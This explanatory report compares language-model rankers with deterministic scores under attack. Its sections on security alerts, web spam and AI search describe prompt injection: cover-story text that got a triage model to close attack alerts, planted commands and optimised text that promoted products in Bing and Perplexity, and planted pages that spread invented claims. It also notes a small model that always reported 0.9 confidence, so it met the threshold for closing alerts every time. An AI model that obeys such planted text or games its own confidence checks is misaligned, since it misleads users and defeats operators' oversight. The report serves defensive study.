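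Zhou and colleagues fixed all the pages before the final test, so the attackers didn't adapt. All four kinds of page had also been used to develop the gate, though with different instructions. Even so, with BM25, 23% of the pages that opened with a tailored summary got through. With the combined retriever, half of the instructions phrased like ordinary questions about sentiment got through. The test didn't include fake reviews without instructions, which would presumably pass more easily.

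The test also didn't show that the gate prevents successful hijacks. The gate removed 83 of the 104 planted pages in the follow-up described earlier, but the researchers had confirmed no hijacks there even without it.

A page that passes the gate has as much influence on the answering model as before. The gate can also hurt honest publishers. It withheld 0.59% to 0.65% of clean results, slightly above the 0.5% target, and it could repeatedly remove one publisher's pages without this being visible in the average. Because the gate filters whole pages, an attacker might also get a rival's product page removed by posting a review there with an obvious command in it.

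### A tested system for security alerts

Few researchers have tested complete systems in which code determines the order. The best example comes from alert triage, where a survey, *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), describes combining several signals into one risk score as a common production approach.

Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated a company with 200 employees and injected attacks of 26 types into its logs. Detection rules produce signals, and a formula combines them into a risk for each person or device:

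$$w = \frac{s}{1 + f/10}, \qquad r_{\text{new}} = 1 - (1 - r)(1 - w)$$

Here *s* is the strength of a signal, *f* is how many times a day its rule fires, and *r* is the risk so far. A signal with *s* = 0.9 from a rule that fires five times a day has a weight of 0.6, which raises a risk of zero to 0.6. A second signal with a weight of 0.5 then raises the risk to 0.8. The risk halves every six hours.

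This formula doesn't use the attacker's explanations, but an attacker might still influence *f*. If the rule fired 80 times a day, the same signal would weigh only 0.1. Canale observed this effect without an attacker. When employees installed 300 harmless new programs a day, the formula's detection rate for malicious new programs fell from 70% to 5%.

Canale first let a language model close any alert it considered harmless. The model removed about 90% of false alarms, but it also closed every alert for 31% to 44% of the detected attacks. An attacker who could write into fields such as a command line, and who saw only the verdict, could make this worse. Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, a small model, closed 19 of 46 attack cases without any injected text, and within eight attempts the attacker got it to close 56% of the other 27. Injecting fixed commands almost never worked. The texts that worked were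 cover stories, such as a claim that the operations team had approved the activity.

The final system limits what the model can decide. Alerts with a risk of 0.9 or more go to analysts without a model call, as do rare and severe signals. The model can close any other alert only if it reports a confidence of at least 0.9. This resembles a ranking with bands, although the model removes alerts rather than ordering them.

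| System | Attacks that reached analysts | False alarms per day | Detected attacks that depended on the model | Of these, lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No language model | 61% | 17.8 | none | none |
| Gemini 4 | 61% | 5.8 | 25 | 0 |
| Gemini 4, three new simulations | 57% | 5.8 | 23 | 4 |
| Small model after one round of training | 54% | 2.2 | 25 | 15 |

In the first three simulations, 102 of the 127 detected attacks reached analysts regardless of the model's answer. The small model lost 15 of the other 25 because it reported a confidence of 0.9 every time, which always met the confidence requirement. A limit in code should therefore not depend on what the model reports about itself.

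The limits explain only part of Gemini 4's result. In one simulation, the same model kept 37% of attacks when its alerts came from a simpler formula and 67% when they came from the final one. Requiring high confidence kept four more attacks in total and added 2.5 false alarms a day. An adaptive attacker failed to hide any of the seven attacks it targeted, but that is a small sample, and the attacker had only four rounds. The simulation also had ideal logs. On real login records from a single source, Canale's methods found almost nothing within a workable number of false alarms.

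### Hiring and inboxes

Research on résumé screening mostly leaves the judgement to the model. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (2026), the model ranks ten résumés listwise. *ResumeShield* (2026) strips hidden structure from résumés, normalises unusual encodings, neutralises instructions and marks the rest as data, but a model still scores the résumés. Neither paper tests a system in which code computes the order.

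There seem to be no tests of inbox ordering. The nearest case is Jacob and colleagues' meeting scheduler, which reads a stranger's emails and passes on only a choice of time slots, but it doesn't rank anything.

### The objection that a formula cannot judge meaning

The main objection to all these designs is that priority often depends on what a text means. A formula based on source and age can't tell a serious complaint from a trivial one by the same customer. Resisting manipulation doesn't make up for a poor order. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) changed how résumés presented the same skills. Decisions by BM25, a word-matching formula, flipped in only 4% of cases, but the researchers warn against concluding that word matching is a better way to screen applicants.

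Canale's results support the objection too. The final system detected 88% of attacks of the types its rules were tuned on, but only 17% of attacks of other types. The language model couldn't catch the missed attacks because it only saw alerts the formula had already raised.

Only the strictest design entirely ignores what the items mean. The others let the model's reading affect the ranking, and the operator decides how much an attacker could gain from that. An operator can also reserve one marked place in the list for the item the model rates highest. A true scoop from an unknown blog could then reach readers, and injected text could win only that place.

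This reply works best where records already give a reasonable order, as they often do for security alerts or news from known sources. It is weakest for open-ended search and large shops, where a useful ranking must rely heavily on text that authors and sellers write.

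## What web search shows about gaming links, domains and dates

Open-ended search is also where fixed formulas have faced attackers the longest. For more than twenty years, search engines have ordered pages partly by signals that programs can count, and site owners who profit from visitors have tried to fake those signals. Their tricks and the search companies' responses show what happens to a formula's inputs once people have reason to manipulate them.

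### Words

The oldest trick is keyword stuffing. *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen, 2004) describes a pornography site that adds thousands of keywords to its home page, often in text that visitors can't see, so that the page turns up in searches for some of those words.

This raises a BM25 score only a little, because BM25 limits the credit for repetition and lowers the scores of long pages. On a page padded to ten times the average length, a word that appears once gets a multiplier of 2.2 / 10.3, or 0.21, instead of the 1 it would get on a page of average length. But spammers can make a separate short page for each search. Gyöngyi and colleagues describe thousands of web addresses that each spell out a product search, such as one for a particular camera's lens case, and all lead to the same machine.

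Google now relies on rules as well as formulas. It bans text that a site hides from visitors to manipulate rankings, such as white text on a white background or text with a font size of zero. It allows tabs and menus that open on a click, so a program can't simply treat all hidden text as spam. In *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024), Google added a rule against producing many pages mainly to manipulate rankings, whether people or software write them. Hidden text is no longer used only to manipulate search rankings. Walsh (2026), in *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years*, reports that white-on-white text has turned up in a US court filing.

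Word matching also depends on how a computer stores the words. The Latin letter H and a Cyrillic letter look the same on screen but have different codes, so a program that compares codes treats them as different letters. In *Boosting Big Brother*, Boucher, Pajola and colleagues (2023) copied articles from Simple English Wikipedia to their own site and altered the codes without visibly changing most of the text. They searched for each article by its ordinary title. The table shows, in percentage points, how much each change raised the share of articles missing from the first page of results.

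| Change to the stored text | Google | Bing | Elasticsearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike letters | 100 | 98 | 99 |
| Letters stored backwards, with a code that displays them forwards | 100 | 77 | 99 |
| Invisible spaces between letters | 100 | 98 | 99 |
| Invisible joining characters between letters | 2 | 98 | 99 |

Elasticsearch is an open-source engine that organisations can run on their own documents, so the problem extends beyond the public web. Someone could use these changes to make a document they have to publish, such as a court disclosure, hard to find by search. They could also write a drug's name in altered letters on social media and on fake websites. A reader who copies the name into a search box would find mostly the fake sites. The trick doesn't work on readers who type the name themselves.

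Ordinary code can fix most of this by cleaning the text before indexing it. Google apparently already did so for the joining characters. Look-alike letters are harder, because the code needs a list of letters to treat as the same. Boucher and colleagues warned the search companies before publishing, so these 2023 results may no longer hold for Google and Bing. Language models need cleaned text too. When the researchers put look-alike or reversed letters into questions for Bing's and Google's chatbots, nearly all the cited sources changed.

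### Links

A page's author can write anything on it, but the links to it come from other pages. Gyöngyi and colleagues note that people originally considered PageRank highly resistant to spam because a few local changes to links have little effect on scores across the web. Spammers responded by creating many pages that link to the ones they want to promote.

Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005), in *Link Spam Alliances*, worked out the best design for such a link farm. A number *k* of boosting pages link only to the page that the spammer wants to promote, and that page links only back to them. Its PageRank is then

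$$p_0 = \frac{1}{1-c^2}\left[c\lambda + \frac{(1-c)(ck+1)}{N}\right]$$

where *N* is the number of pages on the web, *c* is the probability of following a link instead of jumping, and *λ* is the score that arrives through links from outside the farm, such as those a spammer posts on an unmoderated message board.

With *c* at 0.85, 100 boosting pages and no outside links, the promoted page scores 46.5/*N*. A page that nobody links to scores 0.15/*N*, so the farm multiplies the score by about 310. If the promoted page didn't link back to the boosting pages, the factor would be 86.

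Two spammers who each own such a farm can gain more by cooperating. If their promoted pages link only to each other instead of to their boosting pages, each promoted page's score rises from 46.5/*N* to 86/*N*, without either spammer adding a page. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina report that spammers already used all these designs widely. Spammers mainly needed money for domain registration and hosting, and time for setup.

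### Spreading trust from a checked list

TrustRank, which Gyöngyi and colleagues proposed in 2004, is based on the observation that good pages rarely link to spam. Only sites that a person has checked receive a starting share of PageRank, and trust then spreads from them through links. This is the anchoring described earlier as a defence against fake identities, applied to the web.

The researchers worked with 31 million sites indexed by the search engine AltaVista by August 2003. They looked for starting sites from which links led to as much of the web as possible, took the top 25,000 and removed those that no major web directory listed. This left about 7,900. Gyöngyi examined the first 1,250 by hand and accepted 178, all controlled by an identifiable organisation such as a university, government body or company. They needed the directory check because spammers had copied an entire web directory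 onto their own sites, and its many outgoing links made those sites look like ideal starting points.

The researchers tested the scores on a separate sample, which they judged to contain 613 good sites and 135 spam sites. They divided the web into 20 groups in order of PageRank, each with 5% of the total score. Almost 20% of the sampled sites in the second-highest group were spam, and the share reached 50% in the ninth and tenth. When they ranked sites by TrustRank instead, using groups of the same sizes, the top five groups contained virtually no spam. Spam sites from the second PageRank group fell by an average of seven groups under TrustRank.

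TrustRank was much less effective further down the list. Across its top ten groups, 86% of the sampled sites were good, only slightly more than the 82% in the whole sample, and these groups contained 55% of the good sites. More than 13 million sites had no incoming links, so TrustRank couldn't tell the good ones from the spam.

A single link from a trusted page can also lift a spam page above good ones. In the paper's seven-page example, a person checks three pages and finds that one is spam. That page still scores 0.13 because a trusted page links to it, while one good page scores 0.12 and another, with no incoming links, scores zero. The method uses the check only to choose where trust starts, so trust can still flow to a page that failed it. Spammers can get such links by posting them on message boards, or by publishing a useful resource that honest sites link to and hiding links to spam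 in it.

The test also used a snapshot of the web from before the method was published, so no spammer had tried to get around it. The low spam rate at the top of the ranking was therefore measured only against fixed attacks, as with many defences for language models. The 2006 follow-up, *Topical TrustRank*, states that no universal method can detect all kinds of spam at once.

### Rented space and expired domains

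Gyöngyi and colleagues trusted sites whose owners controlled the contents. An attacker can exploit that trust by renting part of a reputable site, or by buying its domain after the registration lapses.

In *It's the worst quality results on Google I've seen*, Confino (2024) interviewed Lily Ray, a search marketing executive, about publishers that lease out space under their domain name. The tenants fill it with product links that earn them a commission, and the pages rank well because of the publisher's standing. Ray also said that after Google moved user-generated content up its results in 2023, spammers began posting links on Reddit, LinkedIn and other sites that the change favoured. This is one practitioner's account rather than a measurement, but it is consistent with the earlier warning about giving a site like Reddit a high weight.

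In the earlier news example, paying to move an article from the unknown blog to the trade site would triple its source weight, so the article could be 38 hours older and still tie.

In March 2024, Google announced rules against site reputation abuse and expired domain abuse. Site reputation abuse means publishing third-party pages, with little oversight, to exploit the host site's ranking signals. Expired domain abuse means buying a lapsed domain and using its past reputation to rank low-value content, such as casino pages on a former medical site. Practical Ecommerce explains that expired domains often keep the benefit of their old links, and that some buyers redirect visitors to another site.

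These rules depend on purpose and oversight, which a formula can't easily measure. A newspaper may publish advertising meant for its regular readers, or run a coupon page if its staff are closely involved. Google therefore uses human reviewers, who can impose a penalty called a manual action on part of a site. Google explains in *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024) that moving the offending pages to another established site may only transfer the problem, while moving them to a new domain with no reputation is far less likely to cause one, because the offence lies mostly in using a site's existing reputation.

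*Google Expands Site Reputation Abuse Enforcement To Europe* (Search Engine Roundtable, 2025) reported a wave of Google penalties in Europe in January 2025. Publishers complained that Google was punishing ordinary sources of income, such as sponsored sections and product reviews. *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the European Commission opened a case in November 2025 under the Digital Markets Act, which allows fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

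Since August 30, 2026, manual actions under Google's site reputation policy have not affected results for people searching from the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein (Google, *Update to the Site Reputation Policy*, 2026). Google may instead separate the rented section from the rest of the site, so that over time it ranks on its own. The penalties continue elsewhere. Rijo (2026), in *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30*, points out that a penalty pushes a page below the place it would otherwise have, while separation only removes the advantage it got from its host. The page may end up in the same place either way, though Google gives no timetable for separation.

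For a deterministic score, separation seems the better model, because the operator can correct the source weight without having to prove what the publisher intended. A private system can do this from the start by giving a newspaper's sponsored section its own weight. Expired domains need a different check, because a fixed list keeps giving a lapsed domain its old weight until someone notices that the owner has changed.

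### Dates

Google tells site owners that a new date on an old page is a warning sign when the content hasn't substantially changed. Sites can also list the date each page was last modified in a file called a sitemap, but Google uses those dates only if they prove consistently accurate.

Suppose an article on the trade site is 48 hours old and scores 0.15. Giving it a new date would raise its score to 0.6. An operator could instead record when the server first received the text and reduce the article's age in proportion to how much of the text has changed. If the site changes 5% of the text, the age falls to 45.6 hours and the score rises only to 0.16.

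This rule stops simple re-dating but makes the formula depend on the text again. A site could have a language model reword every sentence and recover nearly the full 0.6 without adding any information. Keeping the original time of receipt prevents this, but then a page gets no credit for adding important new facts.

### Votes and age

Some sites order posts by readers' votes and the time of posting, without using the text at all. Reddit published its code until 2017, including the formula for its "hot" ranking. For a post with more votes for it than against it, the score is

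$$\log_{10}(\text{votes for} - \text{votes against}) + \frac{t}{45{,}000}$$

where *t* is the time of posting, in seconds after a fixed date. The score doesn't fall as a post ages. Newer posts simply start higher, by one point for every 45,000 seconds, or 12.5 hours. A post with a net 100 votes therefore ties with one that has 10 votes and appeared 12.5 hours later.

Rewriting the post or giving it a false date has no effect on this order, so the votes are the weak point. Because the score uses the logarithm of the votes, going from 1 vote to 10 raises a post as much as going from 100 to 1,000. Nine fake accounts can raise a new post as much as if it had been posted 12.5 hours later, and its higher position may then attract real votes.

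The formula alone can't distinguish nine friends of the author from nine independent readers, so the site has to decide which votes to count. Reddit bans voting with several accounts and organised group voting. Hacker News divides a post's points by a power of its age, but it also uses anti-abuse software and lets moderators change a post's rank. Outsiders can't easily tell how much coordinated voting gets past such measures, since the publicly known cases are mostly those that someone caught.

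### From the open web to a private list

People have gamed all of these signals, at prices ranging from almost nothing for a new date to the rent for a section of a newspaper's site. Search companies have responded by changing what their formulas count and by paying people to enforce rules. That work continues; Rijo notes that Google completed another spam update in August 2026, less than two weeks before the change to its European penalties. An operator who adopts a formula should therefore budget for maintaining its inputs.

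The web search record is much weaker evidence of how often attacks would succeed against a private system with a fixed list of sources. A public search engine has to consider pages from strangers, and many of its signals come from those strangers. A company that reads 200 chosen sources can ignore links, so a link farm would not affect its ranking. Most spammers also have less to gain from manipulating that ranking than Google's, although an intruder who wants to hide a security alert may care about it a great deal.

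The remaining attacks would have to come through the listed sources. An operator can estimate this exposure by counting how many of the 200 sources accept posts from the public, sell sponsored pages or have changed owners since they were added to the list.

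## Live AI products: field tests, web scans and reported cases

AI search products such as ChatGPT's web search, Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity read the open web, which spammers have manipulated for decades. Outsiders can't see how a product turns the pages it finds into an answer, so researchers publish their own pages, ask the product a question and check whether the pages affect the answer. Most of these tests used real pages that the products fetched themselves, whereas the deep-research study described earlier altered search results on their way to the agent.

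### Early tests on Bing and Perplexity

*Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* describes a test of Bing Copilot, Microsoft's AI search tool. In early 2024, the researchers created 50 pages on their lab's website for invented cameras, books and news outlets, and planted commands in some of the pages. They then asked Copilot to recommend a camera, choosing between the invented ones and real models from brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm.

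Without an attack, Bing recommended the invented camera 34.0% of the time and the real ones 57.9% of the time. With a planted command, the invented camera's rate rose to 59.4%. The real cameras' rate stayed at 57.9%, which is possible because Bing could recommend several products in one answer.

The question had to name the lab's website, because its product pages ranked too low to appear otherwise. Another test avoided this by using two of the lab's pages that already ranked among the top five results for its name. The researchers added a footnote to the lab's GitHub page claiming that the page was the only reliable source about the lab's work. GPT-4o and Perplexity repeated the claim, and Bing and Perplexity often left out the lab's main website, which was the top result in an ordinary search.

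A command on one page can also promote another page. When the researchers planted text on one page to promote an invented newspaper on another, Bing cited only that newspaper in at most 25% of attempts, compared with 95% to 100% for direct attacks. But in 80% of the successful cases, the answer didn't mention the page with the command, and someone who investigated the newspaper's page would have found nothing wrong with it.

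In *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2024) used the websites of real products, eight in each of 50 categories. The product a model mentioned first scored 8, the next 7, and so on. In each category, the researchers tried to promote the product with the lowest average score.

Their attack adapts TAP, which later got 40% of tenth-placed products recommended in Yin and colleagues' pipeline. In each round, a language model writes several revisions of each remaining draft. The researchers insert each revision into the product's page and average the product's score over two answers. They keep only the best drafts for the next round and stop early if a draft's average exceeds 7.

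| Model | Average gain in score | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 6.02 | 96% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 5.00 | 83% |
| Mixtral 8x22 | 4.13 | 76% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.38 | 58% |
| Sonar Large Online (Perplexity) | 2.89 | 54% |

A product that rises from an average of 2 to 7, for example, gains 5 of a possible 6 points, or 83%. GPT-4 Turbo was easy to manipulate even though the content of ordinary product pages barely affected its rankings, which depended much more on brand and product names. Planted text may therefore still change a model's rankings when honest descriptions don't.

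Only the last row involves a live AI service. Pfrommer and colleagues took the texts they had optimised against GPT-4 Turbo, repeated each 15 times across a copy of the product's page, and gave Perplexity's model links to these pages. The products moved up almost three places on average, although nobody had tuned the texts for that model.

In that test, as in the camera test, the researchers made sure that the model would read the planted page, so both are closer to the fixed-context experiments described earlier than to a full search. The two tests showed that commercial products were vulnerable to injected content in 2024, but not that an unknown seller could get those products to read its page.

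### When every seller attacks

The camera researchers also asked Bing and Perplexity to choose among four competing listings, and increased the number that contained planted commands. They found that each seller had a reason to attack whether or not others already had, but that the listings as a group received fewer recommendations as more sellers attacked. Hu later modelled this situation as a prisoner's dilemma.

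The losses depended on the model. Claude 3 Opus, which the researchers used through Perplexity, often refused to recommend anything when several listings contained attacks. They saw something similar with plugins, add-ons that let a model fetch outside information. Claude normally chose a neutral plugin that promised news from many outlets. One attack could make it switch to a single-outlet plugin, but with several attacks it went back to the neutral one or chose none. GPT-4 Turbo mostly ignored the neutral plugin, so developers of the single-outlet plugins still had a reason to attack.

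Hu's formula gives a rough estimate of how such refusals could affect sellers. In the earlier example with a 90% success rate, sellers held back if they valued the next period's profit at 0.62 or more of the same profit today. If mutual attacks eliminated all sales because the model refused to recommend anyone, that threshold would fall to 0.50. Refusal would therefore make restraint easier to sustain among sellers who can see each other's attacks. But shoppers would get no recommendation, and two dishonest sellers could prevent an honest one from being recommended.

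Nobody can repeat these tests exactly. The researchers notified the affected companies in March 2024, and Microsoft changed Bing in response. The models and search indexes have also changed since then.

### A false claim on a reporter's website

In February 2026, the BBC reporter Thomas Germain tried a much simpler method that used no hidden commands. Germain published an article on a personal website that ranked technology journalists by how many hot dogs they could eat, with Germain in first place. The article cited a South Dakota contest that never took place. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating the claim, as Germain recounted in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat it, according to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*.

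Germain also invented a ranking of traffic police who use hula hoops. The interviewer searched for it during the recording, and Google's AI Overview named two of the made-up officers.

A third attempt failed. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published an article naming herself the winner of a later hot dog contest, but the chatbot still named Germain. Germain's best guess is that the original claim had more support by then, because the BBC article and several blog posts had repeated it. The BBC article may have strengthened the claim even though it said the claim was false. A score that counts mentions or links would have the same weakness unless it also considered what the other pages said.

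Two successes and one failure are too few to estimate a success rate. The test is also weak evidence about ranking, because almost nothing competed with Germain's page. BM25 would also have ranked the only article on hot-dog-eating journalists first, and so would a formula based on source and date if no other page on the subject was a candidate. The error was the decision to present the top result as fact. A source weight can help with that decision if the operator sets a minimum. If an assistant needed at least one source with a weight of 0.3 or higher before answering, the unknown blog from the earlier example, at 0.2, could not support an answer on its own.

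When Gizmodo asked again after the BBC report, Google's answer was that no prominent tech journalists were known for competitive hot dog eating. ChatGPT first produced a hypothetical list and, when pressed, labeled Germain's title misinformation. The companies may have corrected only that claim or made a broader change, and outsiders can't tell which. The hula hoop search came after the BBC report, so Google had not fully fixed the problem by then.

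Germain says companies use the same method for profit, and points to a study in which about 44% of ChatGPT's answers to "best product" questions cited a blog post in which a company ranked itself first. Gizmodo gives further examples from the BBC report, including a cannabis brand whose claim that its sweets were "free from side effects" appeared in AI answers. *How easy is it to game AI search results?* (Marketplace, 2026) mentions a researcher who got ChatGPT to recommend an invented deodorant brand over real products. These cases show that the method works at least sometimes on commercial topics.

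### Pages planted where little else exists

In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) measured how often data-void exploits work. A data void is a search topic with little or no reliable material. The researchers invented 56 harmless claims, such as that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were always red, and published one page about each. After 25 days, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about every claim in neutral, excited and sceptical tones.

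The planted page appeared in 156 of the 504 answers, or 31%. Of these, 144 cited the page for its content, five used the content without citing it, and seven only listed the link. The page's position was the most important factor.

| Site that hosted the page | Pages | ChatGPT | Gemini | Sonar Pro | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain more than six years old, with existing links | 20 | 38% | 78% | 52% | 56% |
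| New address, submitted to Google by hand | 21 | 43% | 14% | 30% | 29% |
| New address, not submitted | 15 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The writing mattered much less. Guerra and colleagues gave 46 pages five features that are supposed to attract AI citations, such as statistics, technical terms and an early summary, and left them out of ten others. They found no significant difference between the two groups and could rule out a doubling or halving of the odds. But in a separate analysis of ChatGPT's searches on ordinary topics, pages with statistics and technical terms were more likely to be retrieved and cited. The writing may matter more when other relevant pages compete for the same place.

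The subject also mattered. Claims attached to a recent news event did best, and questions that assumed a conspiracy did worst, perhaps because they made the models more cautious.

Users had little protection from planted pages. The planted page appeared in 34% of answers to excited questions and 28% of answers to sceptical ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Of the 149 answers that used or cited a planted page, only 40 contained a warning or expressed doubt. Sceptical wording helped more with warnings, which appeared in 41% of these answers when the question was sceptical and 16% when it was neutral.

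The 31% doesn't measure how often a planted page would deceive a typical user, because every question already contained the invented term or claim. An attacker would first have to get people to ask about it, for example through posts on a parenting forum. The rate also depends on the mix of sites tested. It would have been 56% with only old domains and zero with only unsubmitted new ones. Each attack used a single page, though, and several pages that supported each other might have done better.

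The results by site suggest that these products already favour established domains, whether or not anyone designed them to. An operator who sets source weights by hand would make the same kind of choice openly, and attackers would still respond by buying or renting space on an old domain.

### A made-up concept on ten AI search tools

Attackers who don't own an old domain can post on someone else's. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) began by measuring which sites AI search tools cite. They collected 17,211 citations from ten tools' answers to 120 questions. Four of the tools mainly serve English speakers and six serve Chinese speakers. On the Chinese tool Wenxin, the 20 most-cited domains received 70.8% of citations, while on DeepSeek the top 20 received 20.5%.

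Some tools cited their owners' sites more often than other tools did. Baidu's Wenxin gave 24.4% of its citations to Baidu's own domains, about 14 times the share those domains received from the other tools. Many of the most-cited sites accept posts from anyone. Liu and colleagues tried to open accounts and post on 22 of them, and 15 had low or medium barriers to both.

The researchers then wrote about three topics: an invented scientific-sounding concept, an opinion on a subject people already discussed online, and an invented product. They posted one article on each topic on nine of the preferred sites, 27 articles in all. Every article contained distinctive phrases or numbers, called markers, so that the researchers could recognise its content in an answer even without a link.

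| Topic | Tools that cited an article within seven days | Answers that cited one, after a tool's first citation | Answers that repeated a marker, after a tool's first citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Opinion on an existing subject | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |

The last two columns exclude tools that never cited a planted article and the days before each tool's first citation, so they overstate the attack's strength. Over the whole week, 17.5% of the 1,004 answers cited a planted article and 7.5% repeated a marker. If each topic accounts for a third of those answers, the citation rates are about 39% for the concept, 9% for the product and 5% for the opinion.

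Planting therefore mostly failed for the two topics closest to a commercial or political campaign. Only three answers repeated a marker from the opinion articles after a first citation, and only four repeated one from the product articles. DeepSeek cited nothing on any topic. Qwen never cited the made-up concept but cited the product more often than any other tool. Liu and colleagues think that existing discussion dilutes new posts. They don't claim to have isolated the cause, because the topics also differed in other ways.

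A follow-up with ten more invented topics, ranging from foods to places, had higher rates with only three planted posts per topic. Of its 2,100 answers, 32.4% cited a planted post and 28.8% repeated a marker. Planting failed completely for one topic. Because these topics were also invented, the follow-up confirms that planting works where nothing competes with it, but doesn't show what happens in a crowded market.

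The choice of site also mattered. For five little-known places, the researchers posted one article on a site that the tools often cited and a matched article on a site that they rarely or never cited. The article on the often-cited site was always the first to appear in an answer. The other sites needed at least 20 posts before one appeared, and 40 posts on a self-hosted blog got no citation within a week. Germain's blog worked within a day, but it was an established personal site. The self-hosted blog's failure is consistent with the zero success rate that Guerra and colleagues found for new pages not submitted to Google.

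Liu and colleagues deleted all 27 articles after 11 days, but the Chinese tool Doubao still cited the made-up concept on each of the next four days. An operator who finds a planted item should therefore also clear stored copies of it.

A source weight would have stopped the self-hosted blog but, as with Reddit, not necessarily the posts on preferred sites. Liu and colleagues suggest giving less weight to recent posts by members of the public and watching for bursts of similar posts, but they haven't tested either measure. The first would also reverse recency decay for such posts by penalising them for being new.

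### Paid placement and reported harm

Companies already sell this kind of placement. Liu and colleagues found 13 providers that advertised better visibility in AI answers, with those aimed at English-speaking customers charging $29 to $2,500 a month. They then paid one Chinese provider $14 to promote an invented research topic. Within 28 minutes of payment, the provider had placed 13 posts on five sites, using accounts that had previously posted about unrelated businesses. An hour later, Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated its invented terms, which no tool had mentioned before the purchase.

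The evidence is one purchase and one answer from one tool, again on a topic with no competition. It shows that the service exists and can work, but not how often customers get what they pay for.

*Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Dupré, September 2026) describes a criminal case in which, according to the FBI, a man in Oregon used manipulated AI Overviews to convince women that he was a professional American football player. He and a partner allegedly took $1.3 million from dozens of women. The AI answer served as a background check on the man, who could write much of the material available about himself. Guerra and colleagues simulated this situation.

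Surveys of ordinary answers can measure how often a problem occurs, but they usually can't identify its cause. *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) summarises a November 2026 survey in which the company Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy products from about 151 brands. Perplexity showed a risky site, such as a fake copy of a real shop, in 15% of its answers, ChatGPT in 8% and Gemini in 4%. Of the answers that showed such a site, 57% recommended it, 34% mentioned it without comment and 9% warned against it.

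Exposure to bad shops was highest for small brands and for questions about a brand's regional websites, where there is probably less genuine material to compete with. The survey did not test whether injection caused this exposure. A fake shop can also reach an answer through ordinary search tricks, or because the model can't tell it from the real one. Finding the cause would require comparing each answer with one generated from the same results without the suspect page.

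Cases outside search need the same comparison. White-on-white text in a court filing, like the example Walsh reported, or a hidden line in a résumé shows what its author attempted, but not whether it changed a decision. Testing that would require running the same document through the same model with and without the hidden text, several times each because the answers vary. The court or employer may not have used a model at all. If it did, usually only the organisation that ran the model can do the test, and it may have no reason to publish the result.

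### Google's rule on AI answers

After the BBC's investigation, *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (Ticong, 2026) reported that Google had changed its spam policy in May 2026 to explicitly mention attempts to manipulate AI-generated answers. Google described the new wording as a clarification of rules it already enforced. If so, Germain's page and the commercial examples got past rules that were already in force.

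Little is known about enforcement. The corrected hot dog answer suggests that Google acts on a claim once it becomes news, but the correction came before the new wording and concerned a case that anyone could look up. Podqi's survey came six months after the change and found fewer risky shops in Gemini than in the other two products. Without a survey from before May, that difference can't be credited to the policy. A Google penalty also has no direct effect on an AI product that finds its pages through another search engine.

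The rule will be easier to apply to some methods than to others. Hidden commands already broke Google's ban on text that sites conceal to manipulate rankings. A company's list of the ten best accounting programs with its own in first place is much harder to judge, because honest companies publish such lists too. *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* raised this problem in 2024. Models tend to favour text that closely matches the question, so a shop that claims to sell "the best and cheapest smartphones" has an advantage when a user asks for those. But matching text to likely queries is also a normal part of search optimisation. To decide whether such a page is spam, Google would have to judge whether the claim is true or what the shop intended.

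## How to compare a model ranker with a deterministic score

Most of the tests so far measured whether planted text changed a ranking or an answer. An operator choosing between a model and a formula needs to know which one gives users better results once attacks are included, and attack success rate alone isn't enough to determine that.

### What a success rate leaves out

Suppose a search for running headphones ranks a phone case eighth and a garden hose ninth, and the hose's seller plants text that swaps them. The attack succeeds, but nDCG@10 stays the same because neither item is of any use to the shopper.

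A successful attack can improve a ranking. In the pairwise tests, the researchers planted text in whichever passage the model hadn't chosen. If the model had chosen the worse passage, a successful attack corrected the mistake.

Success rates also depend on where the item starts. Caville and colleagues therefore distinguish Success@k, which counts every item that reaches the top *k*, from Promote@k, which counts only those that started below it. In the tests of *SCI-Defense*, the attacked item ended in the top three in 57% of 1,152 attempts, but the attack moved it there from a lower position in only 41% (467). On web pages, the item was already in the top three for 63.5% of queries, and only 30 of 192 attacks moved it there from below.

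### Four measurements

A fair comparison starts by measuring each ranker's quality with and without an attack, for instance as nDCG@10 on the same queries. These two measurements can miss manipulation that favours a relevant item. If a seller of good headphones plants a fake review and moves from sixth place to first, nDCG may rise even though the seller cheated and may have displaced a better product.

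The comparison also needs to measure how often users see attacked items. *PACT* (2026), which studies news articles rewritten to promote them, reports both the number of places an article gains and the number of target articles in a user's top 50. Places gained can mislead when the two rankers start from different orders. Suppose a formula ranks a spam post from a trusted site fourth with or without injected text, while the injected text raises the same post from 80th to 40th in a model's ranking. The post gains no places under the formula, but the formula's users see it every time.

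Finally, the operator has to count the good items that the ranker wrongly suppresses. For a detector, these are the honest items it removes, and for a formula based on source and date, they are mostly good items from unknown sources. *Hijacking online reviews* (2026), a study of manipulated rating systems, measures how far the best item falls and how far the worst item rises, separately from the average error. A comparison of rankings should also measure these separately, because an average over a long list barely changes when one excellent item disappears.

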